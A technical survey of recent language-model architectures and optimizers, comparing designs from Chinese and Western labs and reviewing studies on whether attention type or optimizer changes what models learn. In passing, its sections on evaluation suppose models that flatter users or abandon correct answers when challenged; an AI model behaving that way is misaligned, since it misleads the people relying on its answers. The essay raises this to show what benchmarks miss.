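Most of the optimizer information comes from *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026), which compares published training recipes. Qwen4-35B-A3B came out only on 4 December (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B*, which summarizes Alibaba's model card, gives the model's attention type, and Faisal's *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model You Can Run* (2026) gives its expert counts. The August preview is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which LMSYS describes in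 *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) as an early look at the Qwen4 architecture.

The eleven rows contain nine different arrangements of attention, which don't divide neatly by country. The clearest example is Mistral Large 3, which resembles DeepSeek-V3 more closely than DeepSeek's own V4.1-Flash does. Mistral, a French company, built it on DeepSeek-V3's design, with MLA, shared experts and a few ordinary layers at the start. The main change is that it has half as many experts, each twice as wide, and sends each token to 4 of 128 rather than 8 of 256.

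Learned selection of which earlier tokens to read does follow national lines in this table. It appears in four of the five Chinese rows and none of the Western ones. Western developers who wanted to make attention more efficient mostly chose windows or running memories, which don't need a separate network to rank earlier tokens.

### How quickly each idea spread

Muon spread fastest. Jordan and colleagues published it in late 2024, and Moonshot used it to train Moonlight, released in February 2025. Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 followed in July. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4, crediting Jordan's group and Moonshot. According to the technology consultancy IntuitionLabs, Alibaba trained most of the Qwen3 family with AdamW. It changed to Muon for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The electronics company Xiaomi moved most of the weight matrices of its MiMo-V2.6 from AdamW to a variant of Muon partway through training.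 Outside China, users include Arcee in the United States, the coding-model company Poolside and Motif Technologies in South Korea.

These laboratories needed more than Jordan's original Muon algorithm. When Poolside tried Muon without Moonshot's correction for matrix size, and with standard weight decay, the experts in its test model began to collapse after about 450 billion tokens. Hernanz recounts that the failure moved up through the first three expert layers until training broke down. Arcee's experts also collapsed in early runs. Arcee then made six changes at once and training succeeded, so nobody knows which changes mattered. DeepSeek uses a correction factor of 0.18 in V4.1-Flash, close to Moonshot's 0.2.

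DeepSeek introduced MLA in May 2024. Moonshot adopted it nine months later in Moonlight and has kept it in K2 and K3. Mistral released its version nineteen months after DeepSeek's. DeepSeek has since switched to compressed entries in V4, so MLA is now used mainly in other companies' models.

Other laboratories adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention more quickly. DeepSeek released an experimental model with it in September 2025, and Zhipu used it in GLM-5 the following February. In August 2026 Alibaba described its own version in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). Even its training schedule resembles DeepSeek's, with the indexer training alone for 1,000 steps before the whole model trains with selection switched on.

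Alibaba changed the indexer to reduce the computation it needs. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores every earlier token separately, which is still slow for very long texts. Alibaba's indexer averages the keys of neighbouring tokens and scores each small block once, so blocks of r tokens need only 1/r as many comparisons. For a text of a million tokens, the attention step runs 7.6 times as fast as full attention when reading a prompt and 4.9 times as fast when writing. Alibaba uses this method in place of full attention in one layer out of four. The other three use Gated DeltaNet.

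Researchers at MIT and NVIDIA in the United States published Gated DeltaNet in December 2024. Alibaba built Qwen3-Next with it nine months later, and has used the same hybrid from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS. Moonshot refined Gated DeltaNet into KDA in October 2025. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, then used Gated DeltaNet in Olmo Hybrid, with the same three-to-one ratio as Alibaba and Moonshot.

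The Russian company Yandex has since adopted KDA too, at the same ratio, for a model with 80 billion parameters described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). In tests with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. These results give outside support to Moonshot's own comparison, which also favoured KDA. *Complex KDA* (2026), from a research group with European and Swiss funding, studies how to extend what KDA can compute.

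Alibaba also based its choice of a hybrid on a direct comparison. It trained three models of 25 billion parameters on 480 billion tokens each, one with full attention in every layer and two with it in only every fourth layer. On nine tests, the full-attention model averaged 49.9, the hybrid with 128-token windows 51.2, and the hybrid with Gated DeltaNet 53.8. These results don't settle the disagreement between Alibaba and MiniMax, because MiniMax's hybrids had also matched full attention on standard tests before the company found weaknesses at larger scale.

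Chinese laboratories also borrow from Western ones. K3 shortens each token's vector before sending it to the experts, which Raschka describes as essentially the same method as in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. OpenAI's gpt-oss had a learned term in the denominator of the attention formula months before DeepSeek used one in V4. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* credits its two-part network to YOCO, a 2024 design that came largely from Microsoft researchers. The model's four-bit cache format follows one from NVIDIA.

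### Where shared designs still differ

Alibaba and Moonshot both use three delta-rule layers for every attention layer, but they handle position differently. Moonshot leaves rotary position embeddings out of its attention layers. Alibaba tried the same change and saw little difference during pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the version without the embeddings was much more likely to keep generating text without stopping, so Alibaba kept them.

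A small architectural change left pretraining results almost the same but altered how the finished assistant acted, so a laboratory cannot rule out behavioural effects just because two designs reach the same loss. The effect was endless output, a malfunction quite different from flattery or a willingness to cause harm. Alibaba gives no figures for the failure rate. The problem may not occur in Kimi models, because Moonshot uses a different delta-rule layer.

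Labs that use Muon also disagree about which weights it should train. Alibaba and Xiaomi train the router with AdamW instead. Alibaba does so because Muon made the router unstable early in training and brought no significant gain later. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu appear to train the router with Muon. Hernanz tested both options in two small models, with 55 million and 108 million active parameters, and got slightly better results with Muon. The labs' models have roughly 50 to 2,000 times as many active parameters, so the result may not apply to them.

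Such differences can show up inside the finished models. Many of them balance their experts with DeepSeek's adjustable bonus, and Hernanz cites an audit of released models in which this bonus often overrode the router. In some layers of Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5, the highest-scoring expert was passed over for most tokens. This almost never happened in DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. V4-Pro was also trained with Muon, so the optimizer alone cannot explain the difference. Two models can therefore match in every column of the table and still route text quite differently.

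### What outsiders cannot see

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their leading models, so any comparison between Chinese and Western designs relies on open-weight models, which in the West are often not a company's best. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models sixteen months ago, in August 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since 2019, according to *Sebastian Raschka's Blog* (2025). GPT-6.2 may have a similar design or a completely different one, and Google's Gemini may not resemble its open-weight Gemma models.

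The absence of learned selection from the table's Western rows is weak evidence that Western models don't use it. Any of the closed laboratories could have adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention from its published report, or invented something like it earlier, without outsiders knowing. The true overlap between Chinese and Western designs could therefore be larger than the table suggests, or smaller if the closed laboratories have important unpublished methods of their own.

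Chinese developers are becoming more secretive too. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). It has disclosed that the model is a mixture of experts with 2.4 trillion parameters. Faisal reports that the small open model uses the same architecture, so outsiders can make a reasonable guess about the large one but can't check it.

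The files released with open weights have to specify the attention layers and the number of experts, or nobody could run the model. They don't have to name the optimizer, which is used only in training, so outsiders depend on technical reports for that information. Sebastian Raschka, who draws diagrams of new models from these reports, finds that they are often less detailed than they used to be (*My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures*, 2026).

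The evidence for GLM-5.3 is indirect. Its report does not describe how Zhipu trained the router, so Hernanz inferred from earlier models that Zhipu used Muon. GLM-5.3 shares a base model with GLM-5.2, and its report cites the GLM-5 report. GLM-5 followed the settings of GLM-4.5, which excluded only a few kinds of weights from Muon. The inference holds only if Zhipu kept those settings when it changed the architecture for GLM-5.2.

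### More designs, from a shared stock of parts

Models clearly differ more than they did in 2023, though how much more depends on the level of detail in the comparison. Raschka's collection of diagrams, described in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery*, has grown to 93 models. Yet in July 2025 Raschka remarked on how similar DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 still were in structure to GPT-2, from 2019. All three alternate a token-mixing step with a feed-forward step, as do the models in the table.

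Most of the new variety comes from combining the same few parts in different ways. Kimi K3 uses an attention design from DeepSeek, a refined version of a memory design from MIT and NVIDIA, NVIDIA's way of handling experts and an optimizer from Jordan's group. No other model in the table combines all four, but each part, or a close variant, appears in at least one other. If one of these parts made models more prone to a particular fault, that fault could appear in several companies' products at once.

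When a laboratory publishes a new design, another generally adopts it within a year. This took about three months for Muon, five for DeepSeek's sparse attention, and nine for both MLA and Gated DeltaNet. These figures include the time spent training the new model, so the second laboratory must have decided to copy the design sooner.

Some differences have lasted longer. MiniMax gave up running memories in October 2025, the month Moonshot published its case for them, and fourteen months later the two companies still disagree. Each has since built a model with more than 2.7 trillion parameters around its choice. Rivals quickly copy a method that saves money without an obvious drawback, as Muon does, but they are slower to agree when the drawback is hard to measure, such as the poor multi-step reasoning MiniMax found in its hybrids.

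Laboratories' designs differ, and a few of the differences are durable, but a model's nationality is a poor guide to its design. A hospital that checked a Chinese model against a European one to get two independent designs could end up with DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large 3, which are nearly the same. Kimi K3 and MiniMax M4 are both Chinese but have little in common apart from their use of many experts.

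## With the same data, does a different architecture learn different things?

Kimi K3 and MiniMax M4 have very different attention layers, but both learned from enormous collections of text that probably overlap a good deal. If the text largely determines what a model learns, the two could still turn out much alike. Theorists can prove that some kinds of layer compute things that others cannot, but experiments so far have given mixed results on whether training on ordinary text makes use of that difference.

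### What each kind of layer can compute

Attention is good at recall. Suppose a model reads a program that stores a row of bits and then checks one of them:

```
bits = [0, 1, 1, 0]
assert bits[3] == 0
```

To predict the final 0, the model has to go back to the right place in the list. Attention can do this for a list of any length, but a running memory has a fixed size, so a long enough list will not fit in it.

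Recurrent layers, which keep such a running memory, are good at following something that changes:

```
a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
a, c = c, a
assert a == 3
```

Any model can track one swap of values between two variables, but after hundreds of swaps among five variables, it has to apply every swap in sequence to know where each value ended up. A recurrent layer can do this because it updates its memory at every token. A transformer processes the tokens in parallel and has only a fixed number of layers to combine the swaps. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a transformer therefore cannot track swaps over texts of unlimited length, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. The conjecture is that circuits whose depth can grow slowly with the size of the input can solve some problems that fixed-depth circuits cannot.

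Some code requires both abilities:

```
bits = [0, 1, 1, 0]
a, b, c = 0, 3, 2
a, c = c, a
assert bits[a] == 1
```

Here the model has to work out that a is now 2 and then look up that bit. If it misses the swap, it looks up bit 0 and gets the wrong answer. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can solve this problem for any number of swaps and any length of list, while a transformer or a recurrent model alone cannot. The hybrid needs to switch layer types only once, and either type can come first. Recurrent layers can find the final position before attention fetches the bit, or attention can fetch the bits for all the variables before recurrent layers swap them.

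Small models trained on these tasks behaved as the theory predicts. The transformer's accuracy at tracking swaps dropped quickly as the number of swaps grew. The recurrent model's recall accuracy fell to 68% with 128 bits, where guessing would give 50%. The hybrid stayed close to perfect on all three tasks.

The proof depends on a feature that the best-known Chinese hybrids lack. When a delta-rule layer updates its memory, it multiplies the old contents by the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where k is the new key and β is the write strength. If k is (1, −1)/√2 and β is 1, this matrix replaces two stored items with their average, which erases the difference between them. If β is 2, it swaps them. Ai2's Olmo Hybrid extends the range of β to 2, but according to Merrill and colleagues, Kimi Linear, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 do not. When the team removed this extension from its small hybrid, accuracy on the combined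 task with 128 swaps fell to 57%, little better than guessing. The theoretical advantage of hybrids may therefore be smaller in the Chinese models.

All these limits apply to a model that has to answer immediately. A transformer that writes down the values after every swap turns the problem into a series of easy steps.

### One curve for two architectures

A layer's theoretical capabilities matter only if the model learns to use them during training. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of this. It compares transformers, mainly of the Llama type, with Mamba, a purely recurrent design. The study analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Some came from published models and others from models of about 420 million parameters trained for the study.

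For each checkpoint they measured the loss on ordinary text and the loss on nine benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, counting only the tokens of the correct answer. Both losses fall as training proceeds, and the checkpoints trace a curve of the form

test loss = K · (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach with unlimited training and size, and K and κ are fitted numbers. The curve leaves out how fast a model learns. If two designs share a curve, one may move along it faster than the other, but whenever they predict text equally well they also do equally well on the benchmarks.

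Changing the training text moved the curve far, and even removing duplicates from a dataset moved it slightly, but replacing Llama with Mamba hardly moved it. The table gives the average loss on a set of benchmarks after about 8 billion tokens of training.

| Training text | Llama | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 4.68 | 4.70 |
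| C4 (general web pages) | 4.78 | 4.75 |

Changing the architecture changed the loss by 0.02 to 0.16. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of C4 lowered the loss by 0.74 for Llama and 0.87 for Mamba. If behaviour were scored by benchmark loss, the effect of data would be several times larger than the effect of architecture.

The architectures differ more on individual benchmarks than on average. When both were trained on FineWeb-Edu, Llama's loss on a set of easy science questions was 5.73 and Mamba's was 5.27. A difference on one benchmark may be due to chance, but even a real one would be hidden in the average.

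Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an architecture for its efficiency without harming benchmark performance. Their evidence comes from very small models, and Mamba never scored above chance on the harder science questions. The study includes no hybrids or sparse attention, and it doesn't establish whether models on the same curve behave alike. One unplanned result suggests that small design choices might matter. A group of published Llama models deviated from the curve, possibly because they use the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, though nobody has tested that explanation.

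### A matched pair at 7 billion parameters

Ai2's models allow a comparison at a much larger scale. Olmo 3 is a transformer with 6.8 billion parameters, in which three of every four layers attend only to a window of 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. Ai2 trained both on about 6 trillion tokens.

Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its final score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer. Faster learning alone doesn't contradict *LLMs on the Line*, because both models could still follow the same curve relating loss to MMLU score. But if they did, the hybrid would match Olmo 3's final loss and MMLU score at the same point in training, so the two reductions should be equal. The larger reduction for MMLU suggests that the hybrid does slightly better on knowledge questions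 than its loss implies.

The two models also had different strengths after pretraining. The hybrid led by 3.4 points on science questions and 3.7 on mathematics, but trailed by 2.5 on code and 1.7 on general question answering. Mid-training, a further stage of training on selected data, removed both deficits.

Merrill and colleagues did not keep the data identical, which is awkward given how much data matters. Olmo Hybrid used an improved mix that Ai2 had prepared for a larger model, and a different schedule for the learning rate. In early trials with the old mix, the hybrid showed similar trends. The team also ran a fully controlled comparison at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same data and optimizer settings throughout. They fitted the results with

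loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. To make up for its larger B, the transformer would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times as many tokens. The hybrid's faster learning is therefore unlikely to come only from the better data mix, though the mix may have contributed to the differences between individual scores.

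The hybrid's higher scores on long text reflect two changes. On RULER, a set of retrieval and related tasks, Olmo 3 scored 70.9 at 64,000 tokens. The hybrid scored 76.9 when Ai2 extended its context in the same way, and 85.0 when Ai2 also removed the rotations that mark word order. So the new layers account for 6 points of the gain, and the other 8 depend on removing the rotations, which Moonshot also did in Kimi Linear. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3, the transformer, scored higher than the hybrid with the same context extension, 95.8 to 92.8.

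### Learning the same things in a different order

Merrill and colleagues suggest why the ability to track swaps might help a model answer questions about history. They treat language as a very large number of small tasks, a few common and most rare, and assume that a model learns each one after seeing enough examples. If the architecture can express a task exactly, a small part of the network can solve it. Otherwise the model has to memorise a table of common cases, which takes more examples and more weights. A more expressive architecture would therefore have weights left over to learn more tasks from the same text, including ones unrelated to tracking swaps.

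In one version of this theory, a less expressive model never learns some tasks, however much data it is trained on. In another, it can learn them but needs more resources, so the gap between designs closes as models grow. The fitted curves showed no clear evidence that the designs differ in E, the loss that remains with unlimited data and parameters. This favours the second version. If it is right, architecture would mainly affect the order in which a model learns things, and two very large models trained on the same text would make similar predictions.

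Another of the team's experiments casts doubt on this explanation. If it were right, a hybrid with β limited to 1, which handles swaps poorly, should have learned less efficiently than one with β up to 2. At a billion parameters, its average loss across the evaluations was slightly lower, at 0.667 bits per byte of text compared with 0.669. Something other than the ability to swap items probably accounts for much of the hybrid's advantage.

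### The pair as assistants

Merrill and colleagues also used part of the Olmo 3 recipe to turn Olmo Hybrid into an assistant. They trained it on long reasoning examples, then on direct answers to instructions, and finally on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table compares the two models before and after the final stage. IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. In AlpacaEval, an automatic judge rates answers to open-ended requests.

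| Test | Olmo 3, before | Hybrid, before | Olmo 3, after | Hybrid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 71.9 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 51.0 | 47.3 | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 80.5 |
| IFBench | 27.4 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 33.3 |
| AlpacaEval 3 | 21.8 | 25.6 | 43.3 | 56.3 |

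Neither model is consistently better on the instruction-following tests, and the gaps are small. The models differed most in how they responded to preference training. The same pairs of answers raised the hybrid's AlpacaEval score by 30.7 points and Olmo 3's by 21.5, but they improved Olmo 3's reasoning and mathematics much more. This would be an interaction between architecture and training objective. If the result holds up, preference data that a laboratory tuned on a transformer could raise a hybrid's scores from a judge without improving its reasoning as much as a transformer's.

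These numbers warrant caution. The paper reports one training run of each model, and the hybrid's reasoning examples included some on tool use that Olmo 3 wasn't trained on. The hybrid's scores also dropped steeply without two particular software settings, probably because small rounding errors build up in its running memory. When that memory was stored at higher precision, scores stayed similar even without one of the settings. An evaluator who ran the hybrid with ordinary settings could mistake a rounding problem for a property of the architecture.

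The paper contains no safety scores. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider what the switch to a hybrid means for safety, and suggest testing whether the two models behave differently.

### Token by token

*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares the same pair in more detail. For each token in samples of prose, code and markup, Li and Merrill gave both models the same preceding text and subtracted the hybrid's loss from the transformer's. The hybrid did better on most kinds of token. Its average advantage was 0.0384 on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.0238 on function words, such as "the" and "of". Since the loss is a logarithm, the hybrid gave the correct word about 3.9% more probability for content words (e^0.0384 = 1.039) and 2.4% more for function words. Its advantage was still larger on content words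 after Li and Merrill allowed for how rare, difficult and repetitive each token was.

The hybrid's advantage almost disappeared when the text repeated an earlier passage, and the gap moved closer to zero as the repeated stretch grew longer, up to the 16 tokens examined. The hybrid also gained more on opening brackets than on closing ones in all seven domains. Predicting a repeated phrase or a closing bracket mostly requires finding something earlier in the text, which attention does well, while predicting an opening bracket or a new noun requires tracking what the passage is about.

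Function words also leave less room for improvement. If only n words fit a slot, perfect use of the context can lower the loss by at most ln n compared with the best guess that ignores the context. This limit is 0.69 for two words and 9.2 for 10,000 nouns.

Li and Merrill checked this interpretation with artificial texts. In one test, the model read a description of two people with different attributes, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and then had to identify which person had one of the attributes. The hybrid did better than chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at intermediate distances. In another test, the model had to close a bracket or markup tag opened before the filler, and the transformer had the lower loss at every distance.

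A third test is relevant to social bias. The text introduced two people of different genders with different jobs and later referred to one of them by job, and the model had to choose "he" or "she". The hybrid chose correctly more often at most distances between the two mentions. A model that loses track of a nurse's gender in the text may default to the pronoun that most often follows "nurse" in its training data. An evaluator could mistake this memory failure for a stronger stereotype.

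The Olmo pair's slightly different data might explain part of the advantage on content words. That explanation would not apply to three smaller models that Ai2 trained on matched data: a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model, each with a billion parameters. Li and Merrill scored these models to test whether the loss on selected kinds of token is useful for comparing architectures during small-scale pretraining. By late in training, the transformer and the recurrent model had almost the same average loss, but the recurrent model did better on content words and similar tokens that did not repeat earlier text. Its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than the transformer's on tokens that completed a repeated sequence of five tokens.

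A small advantage on common tokens can cancel out a larger disadvantage on rare ones. If a fifth of tokens were repeats and the recurrent model were worse by 0.15 on those, it would need to be better by only 0.0375 on the rest to match the transformer's average. A lab that looked only at the average would conclude that the two designs had learned the same things.

### Forgetting a birth year

The weakness in recall is much larger when a model has to answer questions. In the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on at least a trillion tokens each. Some were transformers, and others used one of three linear designs, in which every layer keeps a running memory (gated linear attention, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2). The linear models looked strong on an average of 13 standard benchmarks. With 8 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet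 scored 68.0 and the ordinary transformer 66.9.

Allen-Zhu then gave the models five sentences, each stating when a person was born, and asked for one of the birth years. Without other text, every model was right at least 99% of the time. With 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text mixed in, the transformers still scored at least 99.5%, while the linear models scored between 72% and 98%, depending on size and design. With 2,000 tokens, the best linear model with 8 billion parameters scored 68%, compared with more than 97% for the transformers. The linear models did worse because they had not learned to use their memory reliably, even though it had far more than enough room for five names and years.

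The usual test of recall, which hides an odd sentence in a long text, misses this weakness. In Allen-Zhu's version, the hidden sentence might give the "magic number" for some word, and every model scored above 99% with 500 tokens of background. Such a sentence stands out, which gives a model a stronger cue to store it than a birth year or an operator's instruction in ordinary prose would. RULER, where Olmo Hybrid gained so much, includes many searches for hidden sentences, so it may also overstate how well hybrids recall ordinary facts. The attention layers in a hybrid should help with such facts, but Allen-Zhu's 64 runs did not include hybrids.

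All the architectures did poorly on a slightly harder question. The text gave three people's birth years, then said that each person in a second group of three was born in the same year as someone in the first. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, nearly every model did little better than guessing, which would give 33%. Only the largest transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared with 500 tokens of background. Allen-Zhu's remedy is to put examples of such reasoning into the training text much earlier, which implies that the shared failure comes largely from the data.

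An earlier study by Allen-Zhu supplied many such examples, using artificial tasks and much smaller models. In one task, a model is given links in random order, such as A to C, C to B and B to A, and must name the item a given number of steps from A. With plenty of training examples, transformers could follow two to four times as many steps as linear models. Allen-Zhu traced the difference to errors that accumulate as a linear model compresses and retrieves information. In another task, which measured how many facts from invented biographies a model could store in its weights, linear models stored about 40% more per parameter. These results are some of the clearest evidence that different architectures learn different things from the same data.

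Yet two of the linear designs performed almost identically after a small addition to both. Gated DeltaNet corrects what its memory already holds, while gated linear attention only fades old entries and adds new ones. Gated DeltaNet initially had the better benchmark average at every model size. Allen-Zhu then added small "Canon" layers to both designs, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it and account for less than 0.2% of the parameters. With these layers, the benchmark averages differed by at most 0.3 points, and the training losses nearly coincided, including their small rises and falls. Much of the benefit of Gated DeltaNet's more elaborate memory may therefore have come from easier access to the last few tokens. If so, the large difference in design between the two types of memory has little effect on what a model learns, provided the model has another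 way to use neighbouring words.

These results also weaken the case that architecture hardly matters. Allen-Zhu found that differences hidden by noise at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens become measurable with ten times as much training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models a third of that size on fewer than 10 billion tokens. They found that architecture had almost no effect, which could mean that Llama and Mamba learn alike or that the experiment was too small to show how they differ.

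### A change of attention in a commercial model

DeepSeek has made the closest thing to a controlled comparison at commercial scale. V3.2-Exp is V3.1-Terminus with sparse attention added and some further training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that both versions went through the same post-training. They performed about equally well on benchmarks and had closely matched ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

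People's votes are better evidence of a model's disposition than a mathematics score, because voters respond to tone, caution and willingness to help. But the votes probably tested the new attention very little, because many exchanges on a public chat site are short, and the new attention skips nothing in texts shorter than 2,048 tokens. The two versions could also have matching averages despite behaving differently. For example, a version that flattered users a little more but made a few more mistakes could win as many votes as the other.

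The comparison is even less informative about how architecture affects learning, because V3.2-Exp got most of its behavior from a model with full attention. It is good evidence that a lab can change a finished model's attention without obvious harm. To find out whether the model would have learned different behavior with sparse attention, DeepSeek would have had to train both versions from scratch on the same text.

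### What a score can miss

A hospital that checks one model's advice against another's needs to know whether the two fail on the same questions, and it can't tell that from equal benchmark scores. The token-level results suggest that a hybrid and a transformer have partly different weaknesses, which is encouraging. But a slightly lower probability for the right noun rarely changes a whole answer.

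Dispositions are even harder to see in these results. Nearly all the tests measure whether a model can find the right answer. A test of flattery measures whether a model that has already found the right answer abandons it when the user objects. Two models could have the same knowledge and recall, and the same score on every benchmark of ability, yet abandon correct answers at very different rates.

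The difference would barely change the average loss. Suppose one token in a thousand is the first word of a reply to an objection, and in the test text this word is always "Sorry". If one architecture gives "Sorry" a probability of 30% and another gives it 60%, the second model would back down much more often. The loss on those tokens differs by ln 2, or about 0.69, but the average over all tokens differs by only 0.0007. In the 300-million-parameter model of *Pre-training under infinite compute*, changing only the random seed moved the final loss by about ten times as much.

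## With the same data, does a different optimizer learn different things?

Changing the optimizer doesn't change the network's structure, so two copies of a transformer, one trained with AdamW and the other with Muon, can represent exactly the same functions. Any difference in their behaviour must come from which of those functions training arrives at. Muon updates every direction in a weight matrix about equally and takes a different path from AdamW, but researchers disagree about how much the path matters.

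### A shorter route or a different destination

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the choice of optimizer substantially affects what a network learns. Most research on optimizers is based on intuitions from convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a bowl and every method reaches the bottom, though at different speeds. A neural network's loss has many low points, and different optimizers can settle in different ones. Pascanu and colleagues want researchers to choose an optimizer partly for the kind of solution it finds.

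Pascanu and colleagues use small examples, which they describe as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. In one, a network learned three versions of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one after another, with the pixels scrambled differently each time. Shampoo, an older relative of Muon, retained more of the earlier versions than AdamW or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer. In another, a network learned the digits two at a time, and its accuracy on earlier digits fell much more sharply with Adam than with Shampoo. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not help.

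A rival view is that a better optimizer acts like more data. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, trained more than 250 models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using five optimizers including AdamW and Muon, and fitted the results with

loss = A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β + E

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. Only the two factors ρ differ between optimizers, and both equal 1 for AdamW. An optimizer with ρ_D = 1.5 gets as much out of 100 billion tokens as AdamW gets out of 150 billion. For planning a training run, Volkova and colleagues show that changing ρ_D alone can represent the choice of optimizer.

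Taken to its limit, this would mean that Muon produces the same model AdamW would have produced from more text. Volkova and colleagues don't claim this, since their law describes only the loss. The law also assumes that all optimizers share the same loss floor, E. A lower floor for Muon would mean that it could eventually reach losses AdamW never could. Separate fits did give a floor of 1.90 for Muon and 2.11 for AdamW, but the constants in those fits were too unstable to compare. AdamW's A, for example, was 4,966 with an error of 4,612.

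Comparing models that have reached the same loss would test the two positions. If Muon only acts like extra data, a Muon model and an AdamW model with equal loss should differ about as much as two AdamW models trained with different seeds.

### Two perfect fits that disagree

In very simple models, mathematicians can calculate exactly which weights each optimizer ends up with. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) do this in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* for a linear model with one training example. They replace Adam with sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step, and use a version of Muon with exact orthogonalization and no momentum.

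Suppose the model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights start at zero, and the only training example has inputs (3, 1) and target 10. Many pairs of weights fit this example exactly. Sign descent ends at (2.5, 2.5) and Muon at (3, 1). For a new input of (1, 3), the sign descent weights give 10 and the Muon weights give 6.

Sign descent finds the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. Muon finds the one with the smallest spectral norm, which is the most that a weight matrix can stretch any input. Theorists call these tendencies implicit biases because they don't appear in the loss. A second, different training example would determine both weights, so both optimizers would find the same solution. The bias therefore matters most when many solutions fit the data. That is more likely in fine-tuning, which uses little data, than in pretraining on trillions of tokens.

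For networks with several layers, Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, describe the bias through margins. Consider a network that sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, by the sign of its output. An example's margin is how far the output lies on the correct side of zero. Larger weights would inflate this number without changing any decision, so the definition divides the weights θ by their overall size:

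margin = minᵢ yᵢ · f(xᵢ; θ/‖θ‖)

where yᵢ is the correct label of example i, and the minimum picks out the example the network gets right by the least. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by enlarging its weights, and as it does so their proportions drift towards a large margin.

The outcome depends on how one measures the size ‖θ‖. Plain gradient descent favours a large margin relative to the ordinary length of the weight vector. For Adam, Gronich and Vardi prove that the relevant size is the largest single weight, and for Muon the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices. For the usual combination of Muon on the matrices and Adam on everything else, they find that it is the larger of these two measures, adjusted for the ratio of the learning rates.

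The proofs need strong assumptions. The network must be smooth and homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. Training must take infinitesimal steps on the whole dataset with a falling learning rate, and Muon must orthogonalize exactly. The proofs also assume that the proportions of the weights converge and that the network classifies every training example correctly. Even then, they guarantee only that the result meets the standard conditions for a maximum, which a local maximum would also meet.

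To check the theory, Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to sort 2,048 MNIST digits into odd and even, with ten seeds per optimizer, until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Muon reached the largest margin by the spectral measure, while Adam and its simpler relative Signum reached the largest by the single-weight measure. The networks were compared at equal loss, so extra progress in training can't explain the difference.

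Language models break most of these assumptions. Their residual connections make them non-homogeneous, their developers add weight decay, and training stops long before the loss approaches zero. The theory gives reason to expect Muon and AdamW to tend toward different solutions, but it gives no estimate of how differently two large models would behave.

### Rare facts

Muon's equal treatment of directions should help a model learn facts that appear rarely in the training text. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats some of a transformer's weight matrices as memories that link a key, such as "the United Nations headquarters is located in", to a value, such as "New York City". Each stored fact adds one direction to the matrix. Common facts dominate the gradient, but Muon still gives rare ones a full-sized update.

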